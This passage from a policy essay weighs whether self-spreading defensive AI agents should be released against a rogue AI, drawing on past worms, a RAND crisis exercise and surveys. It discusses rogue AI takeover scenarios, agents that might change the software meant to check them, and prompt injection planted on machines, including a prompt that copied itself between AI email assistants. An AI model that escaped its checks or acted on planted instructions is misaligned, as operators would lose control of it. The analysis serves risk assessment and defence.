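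A language model makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. Each copy of the Toronto worm worked out its own plan, so two copies might attack the same machine differently. This helped the worm recover from failed attacks, but it also means testers learn less about other copies by watching one. Developers could verify the software around the model, as DARPA wanted for its agents, but they still would not know what the model would do.

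A partial remedy is to let the model only propose actions and have fixed software reject any that break the rules. But on a stranger's router, an agent with full control might be able to change that software. Guan and colleagues used containment outside the machines, which is impossible for an agent released on the internet. An agent could also explain its decisions, but its operators would need an independent way to check the explanation.

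AI therefore makes loss of control a more serious worry than it was with Welchia, though less so if the model and the software that checks it stay in the operators' data centre.

### Capture by an enemy

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the NSA. WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within two months, and Halstead and Righetti estimate the combined damage at about $11 billion. The attackers needed a leak to get those exploits, but anyone with a honeypot could collect a copy of a defensive agent released on the internet.

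If an enemy captured an agent, DARPA's restriction to public flaws would limit the damage, because the agent would give the enemy few new ways to break into systems. Signed commands would help protect the agent's other copies.

But the software around an AI agent's model may be more valuable than the exploits the agent carries. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm is limited more by this software than by the model. Criminals who captured a defensive agent might get similar software and combine it with any open-weight model. Here too, keeping the planning software in a data centre would help.

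AI strengthens the objection about capture, because an enemy might also misdirect an AI agent without capturing it. The agent reads text on the machines it enters, and an enemy can plant instructions there that the model may follow. Checking signatures on commands would not prevent this, because the planted text reaches the model as information about the machine. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prompt copied itself from one AI email assistant to another.

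### Telling friend from foe

An administrator who finds an unknown program spreading through a network has to decide quickly whether to stop it. The Toronto worm made connections on unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. A defensive agent that used these methods would leave the same recognisable traces.

Administrators would reasonably treat a defensive AI agent that spreads itself as an attack. In 2003 they had to go from desktop to desktop to remove Welchia, according to Naraine, so such an agent could create a lot of work for the people it was supposed to help.

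A defensive AI agent could identify itself and answer questions about what it had changed, but a criminal's agent could give the same answers. A digital signature from a known agency would be better evidence, although it would prove only who sent the agent, not that it is safe. If the agent announced itself, a rogue AI might also find and avoid it more easily.

Defensive agents might also misjudge each other, as the copies of Claude did in Anthropic's experiment, and agents from different companies or governments would have less in common than those copies. This objection is about as strong with AI as it was before, because fluency doesn't make an explanation more trustworthy.

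### Consent

The antivirus firm ESET distinguishes good viruses, which do something widely seen as beneficial, from "righteous malware", which benefits whoever releases it at the target's expense. Wifatch was an attempt at a good virus. Digital vermin would be closer to righteous malware, because they would slow down an owner's machine to deprive a rogue AI of computing power. ESET proposes that anyone planning to use righteous malware first check the plan against the objections to good viruses. Bontchev compiled the best-known list of these objections.

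A defender can reply that a machine attacking strangers is no longer only its owner's business. An AI agent could also do more to ask the owner's permission first. It could look for contact details, write in the owner's language and wait for an answer, whereas few owners had a chance to see Wifatch's message.

To find those details, however, the agent might have to read the owner's files. Inspecting a machine carefully before repairing it raises the same problem, so precautions that make a repair safer can make the intrusion worse. If the owner does not answer, the agent still has no consent. On balance, the objection about consent is as strong for AI agents as it was for the worms.

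### Escalation between states

Other governments would have to work out who had sent a defensive agent and why. The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues published in October 2025 suggests that a lot might depend on the answer. In the scenario for the first of its two rounds, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the participants did not know who was responsible.

If China had launched the attack, the participants considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response.

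Suppose the United States releases a hunter during a worldwide cyberattack, before it knows who is responsible. Chinese officials would find American software breaking into their networks and might well conclude that the United States was behind the attack. American officials could explain, but if the hunter planned its own actions, they could not say exactly what it would do next.

Agreements made in advance would reduce this danger. In every run of the exercise, participants wanted a back channel to China for such a crisis. Vermeer also thinks earlier planning could let countries coordinate their responses instead of one country acting alone. Each government could then run agents on its own territory, much as each government chose whether to have PlugX removed from machines in its country. An agent could carry a list of foreign military addresses to avoid, as Hajime did with American ones,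 but the list would not include an officer's home router.

The exercise is limited evidence because it consisted of four two-hour sessions with 50 participants in all, and nobody tested a hunter. In every run, participants wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how, and their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, they also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, because vigilantes might destroy equipment that the authorities needed.

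They found it easier to list steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Neither step requires breaking into another country's computers. AI strengthens the objection about escalation, because a government can less easily vouch for an agent that improvises.

### The best case for release

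Suppose a rogue AI is running on two million abandoned TV boxes and cameras. Its copies communicate peer to peer, so there is no server to seize. The manufacturers have closed or stopped issuing updates, and the owners do not answer messages. The number of infected devices doubles every few days. A small intrusion on each device might prevent great harm to other people, and the objection about consent is weaker when the owner has abandoned the device.

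A capable worm could do great harm. Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop exploits as powerful as the NSA's. The median estimate of yearly damage from data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This figure is only a rough guide, because just 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and it concerned worms that people release, not a rogue AI.

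Whether a release is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If a malicious worm would cause $10 billion of damage and a defensive worm has a 20% chance of halving it, the expected saving is $1 billion. A 10% chance that the defensive worm itself causes as much damage as NotPetya would cancel that saving. If the rogue AI threatens human survival, even a small chance of success might justify a release, provided the release does not make the AI harder to stop.

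However, this case supports entering the devices more than it supports self-propagation. One computer sending 10,000 probes a second could try all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in about five days, and ten could do it in 12 hours. The operators could then enter each exposed device from a data centre. A device behind a home router is harder to reach from outside, but an agent could enter the router, move to the device and stop there without needing to spread to other homes.

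Defensive software needs to spread itself mainly when its operators cannot reach the devices themselves. In one run of the RAND exercise, participants thought a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hunter might then have to spread and work alone, but its operators would have great difficulty calling it off, as with Vermeer's internet shutdown.

### Alternatives that do not spread

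An abandoned camera's internet provider can block its harmful traffic or quarantine its connection without breaking into the camera or getting an answer from its owner. Network operators can also act quickly. Pearson reports, for example, that some universities blocked all pings during the Welchia outbreak.

An AI worm could vary its attacks to get past a fixed filter. But if it splits one model across TV boxes in different homes, the boxes have to exchange data constantly, and an internet provider might notice the unusual traffic.

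Providers' main difficulty is coverage, since filters need to cover most machines to match a patching worm and some providers will not cooperate. But infections cluster, as Mirai's did, so it makes sense to start with the providers that have the most infected customers. A provider can remove a faulty filter much more easily than anyone can recall a faulty worm.

Updates from the manufacturer are better when they exist, because the manufacturer can test them on the right models and fix the flaw permanently. A company can still make a mistake when updating its own systems, as Microsoft's outage shows, but it can stop the installation and work on a correction. Abandoned devices are unlikely to get such updates.

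Court-ordered removal can reach devices whose manufacturers have disappeared. If there is no server to seize, a court might let the police access infected devices in its own country from a central server, using a password or an exploit. This would be slower than a worm but easier to monitor and stop.

AI agents that run only on networks whose owners have consented could do much of what Clark wants from his white blood cells. They would not clean abandoned devices, but they would leave a rogue AI fewer useful machines to take over, including data-centre GPUs, which are worth far more to it than TV boxes.

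Some historical evidence suggests that ordinary defences can work. Halstead and Righetti note that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but that better security has since made this much harder. AI may make such attacks easier again. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondents thought that giving trusted defenders new models four months before a public release would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was long enough.

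### Where the comparison with worms breaks down

In some ways the worm cases make defensive AI agents look worse than they might be. Welchia appeared 33 days after Microsoft published the patch, and its author had no evident way to receive complaints or correct mistakes. A government could spend years testing an agent on imitation networks and could publish contact details for its operators. The agent might also be used in a much worse emergency. Few people would accept a disabled Navy network in exchange for removing Blaster, but many would accept one to stop a rogue AI that was killing people.

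In other ways the cases are too encouraging. Blaster could not change its behaviour in response to Welchia, and Mirai could close a port but not invent a new defence. A rogue AI might study a captured hunter, patch the flaw the hunter used, and send the patch to its other copies.

Wifatch and Hajime also caused little reported damage partly because they did little more than guess passwords and close off ways into simple devices. A defensive AI agent pursuing an adaptable opponent through hospitals, banks and telephone networks would have to make much larger changes to much more important machines.
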